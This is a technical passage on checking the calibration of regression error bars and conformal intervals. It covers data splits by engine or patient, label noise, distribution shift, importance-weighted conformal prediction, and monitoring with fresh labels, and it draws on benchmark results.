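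If labels are scarce, merging the validation and calibration sets is safer than giving up the test set. *SpeedCP* (2025), a study of a faster conformal method, tuned two settings on the calibration set itself and compared this with using half the set for tuning and half for calibration. The interval sizes and coverage were similar, though coverage was slightly overestimated when one set served both purposes. With a large calibration set, the chosen settings hardly depend on which cases it contains. This is less likely to hold for a long search on a small set, but a separate test set would reveal any resulting problem.

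Merging the calibration and test sets is riskier, because a correction looks better than it is on the data it was fitted to. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) recommends either a separate test set or cross-fitting, in which the data take turns being used for fitting and testing. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) describes cross-fitting for a calibration curve. The cases are divided into several parts, and the curve is fitted on all but one part and evaluated on the remaining one, until every part has been used for evaluation. The network stays fixed, so this adds almost no computation.

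Nested cross-validation applies the same idea to the whole procedure, and is useful when there are only a few hundred cases:

1. Divide the data into five parts and set one aside.
2. Split the other four into training, validation and calibration data. Train one network per dropout rate, choose the best, and fit the correction.
3. Measure coverage on the part set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside, and pool the hits and misses.

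With 300 cases, coverage measured on a single test set of 60 has a standard error of 6.0 percentage points at the 68.3% level. Pooling the test results from five rounds of cross-validation uses all 300 cases and lowers the standard error to about 2.7 points, although the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the rounds share training data. Searching over ten dropout rates then takes 50 training runs, five for each rate.

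The pooled result describes the whole procedure rather than one particular network, since the five rounds may choose five different dropout rates. A final network trained on all the data has no held-out data left to test it on. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* makes a similar distinction for bootstrap estimates. Refitting only the correction on resampled data shows how much the result varies for a fixed network, which is what someone who will use one finished network needs to know. Someone who retrains every month needs to know how much the whole procedure varies, which requires refitting the network as well.

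### Splitting by engine or by row

A random split gives independent test cases only if every row of the data is a separate case. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured the effect of a random split when rows are not separate cases. They used C-MAPSS, a NASA collection of simulated sensor records from turbofan engines that run until they fail. Each engine contributes many rows, one per operating cycle, and the model predicts how many cycles remain, up to a maximum of 125.

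They fitted each model on 80% of the training data and used the other 20% to calibrate 95% conformal intervals. In one version, the calibration set consisted of whole engines. In the other it consisted of random rows, so the same engine could supply both training and calibration data. They then tested both versions on engines that neither had seen, with ten runs each. The worst group is the range of remaining life with the lowest coverage:

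| Conformal method | Coverage, by engine | Coverage, by row | Worst group, by engine | Worst group, by row | Change in width from engine to row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width (split conformal) | 96% | 90% | 90% | 78% | −24% |
| Adjusted quantiles | 95% | 93% | 85% | 81% | −11% |
| Scaled by the error bar of a Gaussian process | 96% | 91% | 91% | 80% | −30% |
| Adjusted quantiles, with weighted calibration cases | 95% | 94% | 86% | 81% | −9% |

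Calibrating on random rows lowered coverage for all four methods and narrowed the intervals, so the worse intervals looked more precise. The training data already included the engines in the calibration set, and the models' errors on those engines were smaller than on new ones.

A modest difference between engines is enough to cause this. Suppose each error on a new engine is the sum of row-to-row noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a constant offset for that engine, which has a standard deviation of 0.65 across engines. If the model has learned the offsets of the engines it trained on, its errors on their rows contain only the noise, and calibrating on those rows gives 95% intervals of ±1.96. On new engines the total standard deviation is 1.19, so these intervals cover only 90% of the true values.

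Lawal and colleagues could see the loss of coverage because they tested on whole held-out engines. If they had also drawn the test rows at random from engines in the training set, the offsets would have been missing from the test errors too, and coverage would have been close to 95%. None of their four conformal methods used a dropout network, but any model that can learn the quirks of individual engines has the same problem.

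The same applies to patients. In the blood-pressure study, the average error of Monte Carlo dropout was about 1.5 times as large for patients absent from the training data as for those in it. If Gaussian error bars were fitted to the errors on familiar patients, their 68.3% intervals would contain only about 50% of the true values for new patients.

The right unit for splitting depends on how people will use the model. A model for new patients at the same hospital needs a split by patient, and one for other hospitals needs a split by hospital. If a watch will keep measuring the same wearer, later recordings from that wearer are a suitable test. Time series also need a split by time, ideally with a gap, because a randomly chosen hour may be almost identical to the training hours on either side of it. Lawal and colleagues split their engines correctly but divided hourly readings from an air-quality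 sensor at random within the training period. The 93% to 97% coverage they found on held-out hours from that period may therefore be too favourable.

Splitting by unit removes this bias, but rows from one unit still carry less information than the same number of independent cases. With m rows per unit and a correlation of ρ between the hits and misses within a unit, n rows are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

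independent cases. For 10,000 rows from 50 engines and a correlation of 0.1, this is only 478. The standard error at the 68.3% level is then 2.1 points instead of 0.5.

Setting whole engines aside does not fully restore the conformal guarantee for rows, because although the engines are exchangeable, rows within an engine resemble each other more than they resemble rows from a new engine. The guarantee holds strictly if the calibration set contains one randomly chosen row per engine, but a finite 95% interval then needs at least 19 engines.

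### Labels that contain errors

A coverage test compares predictions with labels, and labels can be wrong. If the label noise is independent of the model's error, the variances add:

$$\text{observed error}^2=\text{true error}^2+\text{label noise}^2$$

If the model's error and the label noise are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, the observed error has a standard deviation of 1.41. Error bars of 1.41 pass a check against the labels, but their 68.3% intervals contain the true value 84% of the time. Error bars of 1 would be right for the true value, but they cover only 52% of the labels and so look badly overconfident.

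An error bar of 1.41 is correct for predicting the next equally noisy measurement, but too wide for predicting the quantity itself.

In *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise*, Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer (2025) tested this with networks that estimate a person's age from hand scans or chest X-rays. They added Gaussian noise to the calibration labels, with a standard deviation one-fifth that of the ages, and constructed 90% conformal intervals. The intervals covered 90% of the true ages in both tasks when the calibration labels were clean, but 94% for the hand scans and 96% for the chest X-rays when the labels were noisy. The noise increased the average width by 42% and 64%, respectively, although the fitted multipliers, which should determine the width, rose by only 38% and 50%.

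To correct this, Cohen and colleagues estimate what the coverage would be without the noise, and shrink the intervals until that estimate reaches 90%. With the correct noise level, coverage of the true ages was 90.1% and 90.6%. When they assumed a noise level a quarter too high or too low, coverage stayed between 88.5% and 91.5%.

In practice the noise level is usually unknown. Cohen and colleagues suggest estimating it from the smallest variances the network predicts, assuming that some cases are so easy that only label noise remains. This gave 0.205 for a true value of 0.2 and 0.314 for a true value of 0.3. If a task has no easy cases, the method will overestimate the noise and make the corrected intervals too narrow. When two people have labelled the same cases independently, half the average squared difference between their labels is a more direct estimate of the noise variance, although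 it misses any error that both people make.

Correcting a model towards unreliable labels can also do harm. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that recalibrating binary classifiers to agree with annotators can worsen their calibration against the true classes.

### Labels from another program

In the galaxy catalogue, both the training labels and the test labels come from GALFIT, a program that fits a smooth bulge and disk to each image. Coverage therefore measures agreement with GALFIT. Random errors in the fits act like label noise and make the error bars too wide for the true values. A systematic error makes them too narrow, because the network learns to reproduce it. If GALFIT overestimated every radius by one error bar, a network that learned this bias could show 68.3% coverage on the test set but cover only 48% of the true radii.

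Sarkar and colleagues inspected about 300 fits in each of their six samples and found components with implausibly thin shapes, bulges and disks with widely separated centres, and models that left much of the light unexplained. Their quality rules then removed 31% to 36% of the fits in five samples and 51% in the sample of distant galaxies in the g filter. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but the coverage test may leave out many mergers and clumpy galaxies, which the bulge-and-disk model describes poorly. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that their validation applies most directly to galaxies that suit the model.

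They also compared the network's predictions with two outside catalogues. For about 19,000 bright, nearby galaxies in one catalogue, the rank correlations were 0.87 for the bulge share, 0.96 for the radius and 0.97 for the flux. A rank correlation would stay the same if every radius were 10% too large, but plots of the median predictions can reveal such a bias. The plots showed disagreement mainly for galaxies smaller than the atmospheric blur in the older images. Both outside catalogues also come from fitting smooth light profiles, so these comparisons would not reveal a bias common to all such fits.

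Simulated data avoid this problem because the true values are known. Wibbeke and colleagues consider them the most promising way to test calibration measures. The developers of the galaxy network had already checked its coverage on simulated galaxies. To expose a bias from the bulge-and-disk model, the simulated galaxies would also need the spiral arms, bars and clumps that the model leaves out.

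## When deployment data differ from the validation data

A coverage check measures calibration only for cases like those in the test set, even when the test cases are untouched, the units are independent and the labels are correct. Deployment data are the cases on which people later use the model. A distribution shift is any difference between their distribution and that of the validation data, and its effect on the error bars depends on what has changed.

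In the mildest case, the deployment data contain the same kinds of input as the validation data but in different proportions, and each input still has the same range of possible answers. For example, a survey with a more sensitive camera records a larger share of faint galaxies.

In extrapolation, some inputs lie outside the range of the validation data, such as the temperature on a day hotter than any in a power plant's records. The validation errors provide no direct information about the model's errors on those inputs.

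The relation between input and target can also change, so that the same input has a different correct answer. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a cough, which suggested a different illness during the COVID-19 pandemic than it does now. The inputs may look ordinary, so a check on the inputs alone cannot detect this kind of change.

A shift in the inputs does not always reduce coverage. *SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor whose error is exactly 1 for every input, so an interval of ±1 keeps its coverage however the inputs shift. Coverage can fall when errors vary between inputs in ways the error bars do not reflect.

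### A changed mix of bright and faint objects

Suppose a model's 68.3% intervals cover 80% of bright objects and 60% of faint ones. On a validation set with equal numbers of each, coverage is 70%, which looks slightly conservative. If nine in ten deployment objects are faint, coverage falls to

$$0.1\times 80\%+0.9\times 60\%=62\%$$

Only the proportions of the objects have changed. If the developer tuned on the even set, lowering the dropout rate to bring coverage there from 70% down to 68.3%, deployment coverage would drop further, to about 60%.

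The developer can predict this loss without new labels, because the calculation needs only the coverage in each group and the new mix. With 500 validation objects of each kind, however, the standard error of the coverage estimate rises from 1.4 points for the even mix to 2.0 points for the faint-heavy one, because nearly all the weight is now on the 500 faint objects.

If coverage were 68.3% in both groups, changing the mix would not change the average coverage. Group-wise calibration therefore protects against this kind of shift, provided the groups capture the differences that affect coverage.

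### The mix in the galaxy catalogue

Sarkar and colleagues deliberately introduced this kind of shift in their catalogue. Most of its galaxies are faint, but the researchers drew their labelled sample equally from several brightness bins, three for the nearest galaxies and two for each of the more distant groups. They argue that training data should cover the whole range of galaxies well, and that copying the natural mix can harm predictions for rare types.

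There is good reason to even out the training set, but the same sample also supplied the test galaxies and the validation galaxies used to set the dropout rate. The average test coverage of 72% to 75% at the 68% level was therefore measured on a sample with a larger share of bright galaxies than the catalogue has.

Coverage could be higher or lower in the catalogue than in the test set. The network rightly gives faint galaxies wider error bars, but the coverage table does not separate bright and faint galaxies, so it does not show whether those error bars are wide enough. Weighting each test galaxy by its bin's share of the catalogue, divided by that bin's share of the test set, would give an estimate of coverage in the catalogue. Most test sets have about 2,100 galaxies, enough for a useful estimate in every bin.

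The quality cuts, which removed about 30% of the labelled galaxies in most samples, are harder to correct for. The catalogue still includes the kinds of galaxy they may have removed, such as mergers, and weighting the test set cannot make up for galaxies it lacks. For the nearest galaxies in the r filter, the cuts removed 32% of the fits, and average coverage on the remaining test galaxies was 72%. If the same share of the catalogue would fail the cuts, its true coverage could be between 49% and 81%, depending on how often the intervals contain the true value for those galaxies. The true bulge share of a merging galaxy is itself hard to define, so part of this uncertainty comes from the target rather than the error bars.

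To guard against extrapolation, Sarkar and colleagues also removed galaxies whose predicted radius or brightness lay more than 0.5 arcseconds or 0.5 magnitudes, respectively, beyond the range of the training data. This excluded between 0.2% and 5.9% of each sample. However, a galaxy unlike those in the training data would stay in the catalogue if its predicted radius and brightness fell within these limits.

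### Shifted images

An earlier benchmark, *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023), tested 90% intervals on images. Before testing, the researchers widened or narrowed every interval by the same amount at both ends until coverage on the validation images was exactly 90%. Apart from sampling error, any drop in coverage on the test images therefore came from differences between the validation and test images.

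They compared five methods that always return an interval, including conformal prediction, quantile regression and ensembles, but not dropout. On two simulated datasets without a shift, all five methods covered close to 90% of the test cases. The results with different test images were:

| Quantity to predict | Validation images | Test images | Coverage of the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells (simulated) | 50 to 150 cells | 1 to 200 cells | About 59% for an ensemble with predicted variances |
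| Wealth of a region, from satellite images | Some African countries | Other African countries | 82–89% |
| Tumour area in brain scans | Scans from one collection | Other scans from that collection | 82–89% |
| Volume of a heart chamber | After contraction, when it is small | Before contraction, when it is large | 60–80% |
| Area of a skin lesion | Austria | Australia | 82% at best |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue (histology) | Two collections | A third, with different tissue preparation | 55–70% for most methods |
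| Area of buildings, from the air | Two dense American cities | A more rural European area | 81% at best |

No method reached 90% on any of the six real-world datasets. Conformal prediction failed along with the others, because its guarantee requires exchangeable data.

In the cell-counting test, about half of the possible counts were within the range seen in the training and validation images. If the ensemble's intervals still covered 90% of the test images in that range, they covered only about 27% of the rest. Gustafsson and colleagues also narrowed the range of counts in the training and validation images in stages, from the full range to 50–150 cells, and coverage on the test images fell each time. The loss of coverage depended on the size of the shift, which is a reason to measure the shift instead of assuming that any shift makes the intervals useless.

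They also tried refusing to predict for unusual images. One version measured how far an image's values in the network's last layers were from those of the training images, and refused any image that was farther away than 95% of the validation images. This worked well compared with the other methods, but the intervals for the accepted images were still too narrow on many datasets.

### An engineering benchmark with three degrees of shift

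The October 2026 benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, which also compared calibration by row and by engine, is more directly relevant to tuned dropout networks. It compared twelve methods on seven datasets at three degrees of shift. The researchers chose all settings using only the source data, which were the data available for training and tuning, as a developer would have to do before deployment.

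Without shift, they split the source data at random, except that they kept each engine's records together. For most of the mild-shift tests, they made cases with high values of one variable, such as temperature, more common in the test set but kept the whole range in both sets. A case one standard deviation above the mean had an 18% chance of entering the source data, and one equally far below had an 82% chance. Hard shift separated the two sets completely:

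| Quantity to predict | Source data | Hard-shift test data |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | Up to 28 days old | Older than 28 days |
| Heating needs of a building | Glazing of up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Output of a power plant | The coolest three-quarters of hours | The hottest quarter |
| Drag on a yacht hull | Lower speeds | Higher speeds |
| Wear in a ship's gas turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
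| Remaining life of a turbofan engine | Engines with one type of fault | Engines from a set with an additional fault type |
| Carbon monoxide, from a street sensor | Before 1 December 2004 | From 1 December 2004 |

The inputs in the engine and sensor tests largely overlap with the source data, so the change is in the relation between input and target. The other five tests involve extrapolation.

Each dropout network returned a mean and a variance, and Lawal and colleagues combined the outputs of 100 passes with the total-variance formula. They searched dropout rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% together with other settings, and kept the combination with the best interval score on held-out source data. The table gives the coverage of the 95% intervals, averaged over the datasets. Width is the average interval width as a share of the target's full range.

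| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Worst group, mild shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| Bayesian network with sampled weights | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 29% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 56% |
| Boosted trees, mean and variance | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 15% |
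| Boosted trees, quantiles | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 25% |
| Random forest, quantiles | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 26% |
| Neural network, quantiles | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 27% |
| Conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformal, adjusted quantiles | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 31% |
| Conformal, scaled by a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
| Conformal, adjusted quantiles with weighted cases | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88%, where it answered | 36% |

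Under hard shift, the dropout intervals missed 35% of the true values instead of 5%. Among the methods that always return an interval, only the two based on Gaussian processes had higher coverage, and their intervals were about twice as wide.

Coverage fell because the errors grew faster than the error bars. The typical error of the dropout networks rose from 5% of the target's range without shift to 23% under hard shift. Across 77 combinations of method and dataset, coverage tended to fall more where error grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

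How a method fails in extrapolation depends on what it assumes outside the range of its training data. Buildings with 40% glazing needed 25.4 units of heating on average. Tree-based methods predicted 22.8, the value they had learned for 25% glazing, because a tree's prediction stays constant beyond the last value at which it splits the data. Their intervals did not change either, and covered only 2% to 4% of cases. The deep ensemble continued the upward trend and predicted 24.5. The Gaussian process's prediction fell back towards its overall average, to 21.9, but its interval widened.

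The deep ensemble's wider intervals tended to go with larger errors, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 under hard shift, so rescaling on labels from the new conditions might repair its coverage. The benchmark did not test whether a scaling factor fitted on source data would help, and it did not rescale the dropout error bars either.

### What tuning on the old data achieved

Lawal and colleagues then asked whether better results on validation data led to better results on test data. For eight methods with adjustable settings, they measured how much the interval score improved over the default settings, and compared the improvement on held-out source data with the improvement on test data. Eight methods, seven datasets and five repeats gave 280 comparisons at each degree of shift.

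| | No shift | Mild shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between validation gain and test gain | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Comparisons in which the tuned settings beat the defaults | 59% | 58% | 49% |

Under hard shift, choosing settings on source data was on average no better than chance, but individual effects were large in both directions. For Gaussian processes, the search chose the kernel, which controls how quickly the similarity between two cases declines with distance. With conformal scaling, the chosen kernels lowered coverage from 100% to 54% on the ship data and raised it from 25% to 72% on the building data. The kernel determines how the model behaves far from the source data, which the source data cannot test.

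These correlations describe tuning in general rather than the dropout rate alone, because they combine eight methods and the dropout search also varied the network's width, weight decay and learning rate. The same argument applies to the dropout rate, though, because tuning it on data from the old range does not make the spread grow with the errors outside that range.

The mild-shift results are the best evidence that a validation set with the wrong proportions is still useful for choosing a dropout rate, as long as it covers the range of deployment cases. Dropout coverage fell by only three points, and the loss was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The gains from tuning carried over at least as well as they did without a shift. The developer should still check groups separately, since the dropout intervals missed 15% of cases in the worst group, three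 times the nominal 5%.

### A sensor's first winter

The carbon monoxide data come from a cheap sensor device that stood next to an accurate reference instrument on an Italian city road from March 2004 to April 2005. The models learned to predict the reference reading from the cheap device's signals, temperature and humidity. In the hard-shift test, Lawal and colleagues trained the models on the hours before 1 December and applied them to the 2,573 hours that followed.

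Cold weather and sensor ageing had changed what a given signal meant, but a range check on the inputs would have given little sign of this, since no more than 1.6% of the winter hours fell outside the old range on any one input. The Gaussian process's 95% intervals covered only 69% to 74% of cases in each month from December to March. The deep ensemble covered 77% to 84%, and conformal intervals with adjusted quantiles covered 86% to 93%.

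Coverage dropped as soon as the season changed and then stayed low. It had been close to nominal on held-out hours from the earlier months, so testing on those hours did not reveal the problem. Even so, this was the mildest of the seven hard shifts, with average coverage between 71% and 92% across the methods that always return an interval. The monthly results come from a single run of each method, and Lawal and colleagues do not break down dropout's results by month.

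### New steels and new sources

The size of the loss can also depend on what counts as new. Volkov and colleagues examined predictions of the tensile strength of steel, using boosted trees with conformal adjustment of the quantiles. They left out different units in turn and measured the coverage of nominal 90% intervals:

| What was new in the test data | Coverage | Average width (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
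| Individual records only | 91.0% | 378 |
| The grade of steel | 83.1% | 357 |
| The whole family of steels | 76.1% | 385 |
| The source of the measurements | 37.6% | 412 |

On data from a new source, the intervals were only 9% wider than under a random split but missed more than 60% of the true values, so a user could hardly have detected the problem from the widths.

The fall in coverage to 37.6% has no single explanation. A new source may supply different steels and also measure them differently, so the test can combine a changed mix of steels, extrapolation beyond the training data, and a changed relation between inputs and outputs. The published tables cannot separate these causes. They do show that "new data" is too vague a description for a coverage test, because the same method can look well calibrated or nearly useless depending on which data the developer held out.

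### Validation on whole sites, seasons or operating conditions

The most direct remedy is to make the validation data resemble the intended use. A developer who expects new sources of steel can leave out one source at a time, and one who expects hotter days can train on cool hours and validate on the hottest. Lawal and colleagues recommend splitting along whichever variable will change in deployment, such as age, operating conditions or calendar time. Such a split is not always possible. The street sensor's record contained only one winter, so there were no winter data to validate on before that winter arrived.

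Coverage at one held-out site can also be a poor predictor of coverage at the next. Volkov and colleagues simulated data from twelve groups and measured coverage on two randomly chosen groups that the model had not seen. Over 20 repeats, coverage averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.5 points, compared with an average of 90.6% for a random split. A single test could easily have shown 80% or 30%, and averaging five independent tests would still leave a standard error of about 13 points. With only a few sites, a developer can learn that coverage is at risk but not how low it will be at a particular new site.

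### Weighting the validation cases

Importance-weighted validation extends the calculation for bright and faint objects to any kind of input. Each validation case receives a weight

$$w(x)=\frac{\text{density of } x \text{ in the deployment data}}{\text{density of } x \text{ in the validation data}}$$

The developer then uses the weighted coverage or the weighted average of a score to choose the dropout rate. In the earlier example, bright objects have a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and faint ones have a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. These weights give the correct deployment coverage of 62%.

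For more complicated inputs, a classifier trained to distinguish validation inputs from unlabelled deployment inputs can estimate the weights. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives an input a 90% probability of coming from deployment, the weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

Unequal weights make the validation set less informative. A common estimate of its effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

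With the weights above, 500 bright and 500 faint objects have an effective sample size of 610. If one validation case has nearly all the weight, the effective sample size is close to 1, however many cases there are.

Weighting cannot correct for extrapolation, because the denominator of the weights is zero where there are no validation data. Lawal and colleagues therefore argue that it would not have made tuning work in their extrapolation tests. Weighting also cannot correct for a changed relation between input and target. If the same sensor signal corresponds to different target values in autumn and winter, the errors from autumn hours with that signal do not represent the errors in winter.

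### Weighted conformal prediction and abstention

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, applied the same weights to conformal intervals. Covariate shift means that the distribution of the inputs changes while their relation to the target stays the same. For a 95% interval, the method works as follows:

1. Calculate the conformal score of every calibration case and give the case its weight w.
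2. Add the weight of the new case, with an infinite score.
3. Go through the scores from smallest to largest, adding up the weights.
4. Use the score at which the sum reaches 95% of the total weight to set the width of the interval.

With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. With correct weights, average coverage under the new mix is at least 95%. The guarantee also requires overlap, meaning the calibration distribution must include every kind of input that can occur in deployment (*KMM-CP*, 2026).

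Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise. They created a shift by resampling the test cases, so they knew the weights exactly. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, and weighted intervals covered 90.8%. Weighting made coverage vary more between repeats because it reduced the effective sample size.

The infinite score in step 2 matters when the new case has a large weight. Suppose the calibration cases have a total weight of 100. If the new case has a weight of 10, the calibration cases make up 91% of the total, so no finite score reaches 95% and the interval is infinitely long. The interval is infinite for any weight above about 5.3. Lawal and colleagues count such an interval as an abstention because it gives no usable prediction.

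In one benchmark, weighted conformal prediction abstained on 85% of hard-shift cases on average, and on 98% in the five extrapolation tests. Abstaining is appropriate when the calibration data contain no information about the new conditions, but someone then has to handle those cases, for instance by taking a measurement or adding a safety margin. The intervals the method does give can still be unreliable. For concrete, it answered only 3% of cases, about eight per run, and its intervals covered 67% of them.

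Abstention is a less reliable warning when the relation between the inputs and the target changes. The method abstained on 37% of the engine cases and 68% of the winter sensor hours. Its intervals covered 97% of the remaining engine cases and 95% of the remaining sensor hours, but this coverage was not guaranteed, because one cannot tell from the inputs how much the relation has changed.

The method was most useful under mild shift. On the six datasets other than the engines, weighting raised average coverage from 91% to 95%, and coverage in the worst group from 83% to 92%. These figures exclude the cases on which the method abstained. It rarely abstained when the effective sample size was above 120, but did so on 54% of the building cases, where the effective size was 12, and on 76% of the yacht cases, where it was 7.

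The limiting factor was the amount of relevant calibration data, not the accuracy of the estimated weights. When Lawal and colleagues repeated the mild-shift test with the exact weights, the method abstained on 28% of cases, slightly more than the 26% with estimated weights.

The largest weight can make the effective sample size look too small. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), cases in one rare group have a weight of about 21 and all others about 0.99. A guarantee based on the largest weight treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller. By the formula above, the effective sample size falls by only about a sixth, because so few cases have the large weight. The calibration set still contains very few examples from the rare group, however.

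### Correcting for the training population in lensing

Weights can also correct the predictions themselves. Perreault Levasseur and colleagues tested their lensing network on images simulated the same way as its training images. In *Hierarchical Inference With Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wagner-Carena, Park and colleagues (2020) consider such a test insufficient, because the network also learns from its training images which lenses are common. If real lenses have a different distribution, the network's predictions are biased towards the training population.

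Suppose the true values for the training lenses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each image gives a measurement with a Gaussian error of standard deviation 1. The best prediction is halfway between the measurement and 0, with an error bar of 0.71. For lenses like those in training, the 68.3% intervals cover 68.3% of the true values. If the real lenses have a mean of 2 and the same spread, the predictions average only 1, and the intervals cover just 33% of the true values. The measurement error is the same as before, but the most probable value for a given image has changed.

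A large sample of lenses can reveal this bias without any labels. In the example, predictions that average 1 instead of 0 imply a population mean of 2. Hierarchical inference uses this kind of information as follows:

1. Draw samples from the network's predictive distribution for each image.
2. Propose a distribution for the whole population, and weight each sample by its density under the proposal divided by its density in the training data.
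3. Find the population distributions that best explain all the images together.
4. Use the resulting weights to correct the predictions for individual lenses.

Wagner-Carena and colleagues tested the method on simulated lens populations very different from the training set. It removed most of the bias and recovered the populations. The procedure, including training, takes about a day for thousands of lenses.

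The correction depends on a broad training set and a realistic simulator. Wagner-Carena and colleagues used the same family of lens models for training and testing. *Hierarchical Inference of the Lensing Convergence from Photometric Catalogs* (2022), a related study of matter along the line of sight, used a deliberately broad training distribution to keep the weights stable. All eight of its test populations, including one that barely overlapped with the training data, came from the same simulations as the training data. Neither study shows whether the error bars remain calibrated when real images differ from simulated ones.

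### Monitoring with fresh labels

Reliably detecting a change in the relation between input and target requires labels from deployment. Volkov and colleagues suggest tracking the coverage of recent predictions and investigating whenever 90% intervals cover less than 85% of targets. They do not establish how often this rule would raise false alarms, but for independent cases the rate follows from the binomial distribution. If true coverage is 90%, observed coverage falls below 85% in about 12% of batches of 50 cases and about 4% of batches of 100. If true coverage has dropped to 83.1%, as it did for new grades of steel, a batch of 100 triggers the alarm only about 65% of the time.

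The size of the errors can give an earlier warning. If errors double while the error bars stay the same, the mean squared normalised error rises from about 1 to about 4. For a calibrated model with Gaussian errors, the standard error of this mean over 20 cases is 0.32, so 20 independent labels would usually be enough to detect the increase. A single outlier could also cause such a rise, and a few labels from one afternoon would be weak evidence about the rest of the winter.

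Monitoring is practical only if labels arrive in time. A street sensor needs occasional readings from a reference instrument, and an engine's remaining life is known for certain only when the engine fails. Once labels arrive, they can serve as a new calibration set, or an adaptive conformal method can adjust its intervals with each new label. Lawal and colleagues regard it as an open question how few labels such methods need to restore coverage after operating conditions change.
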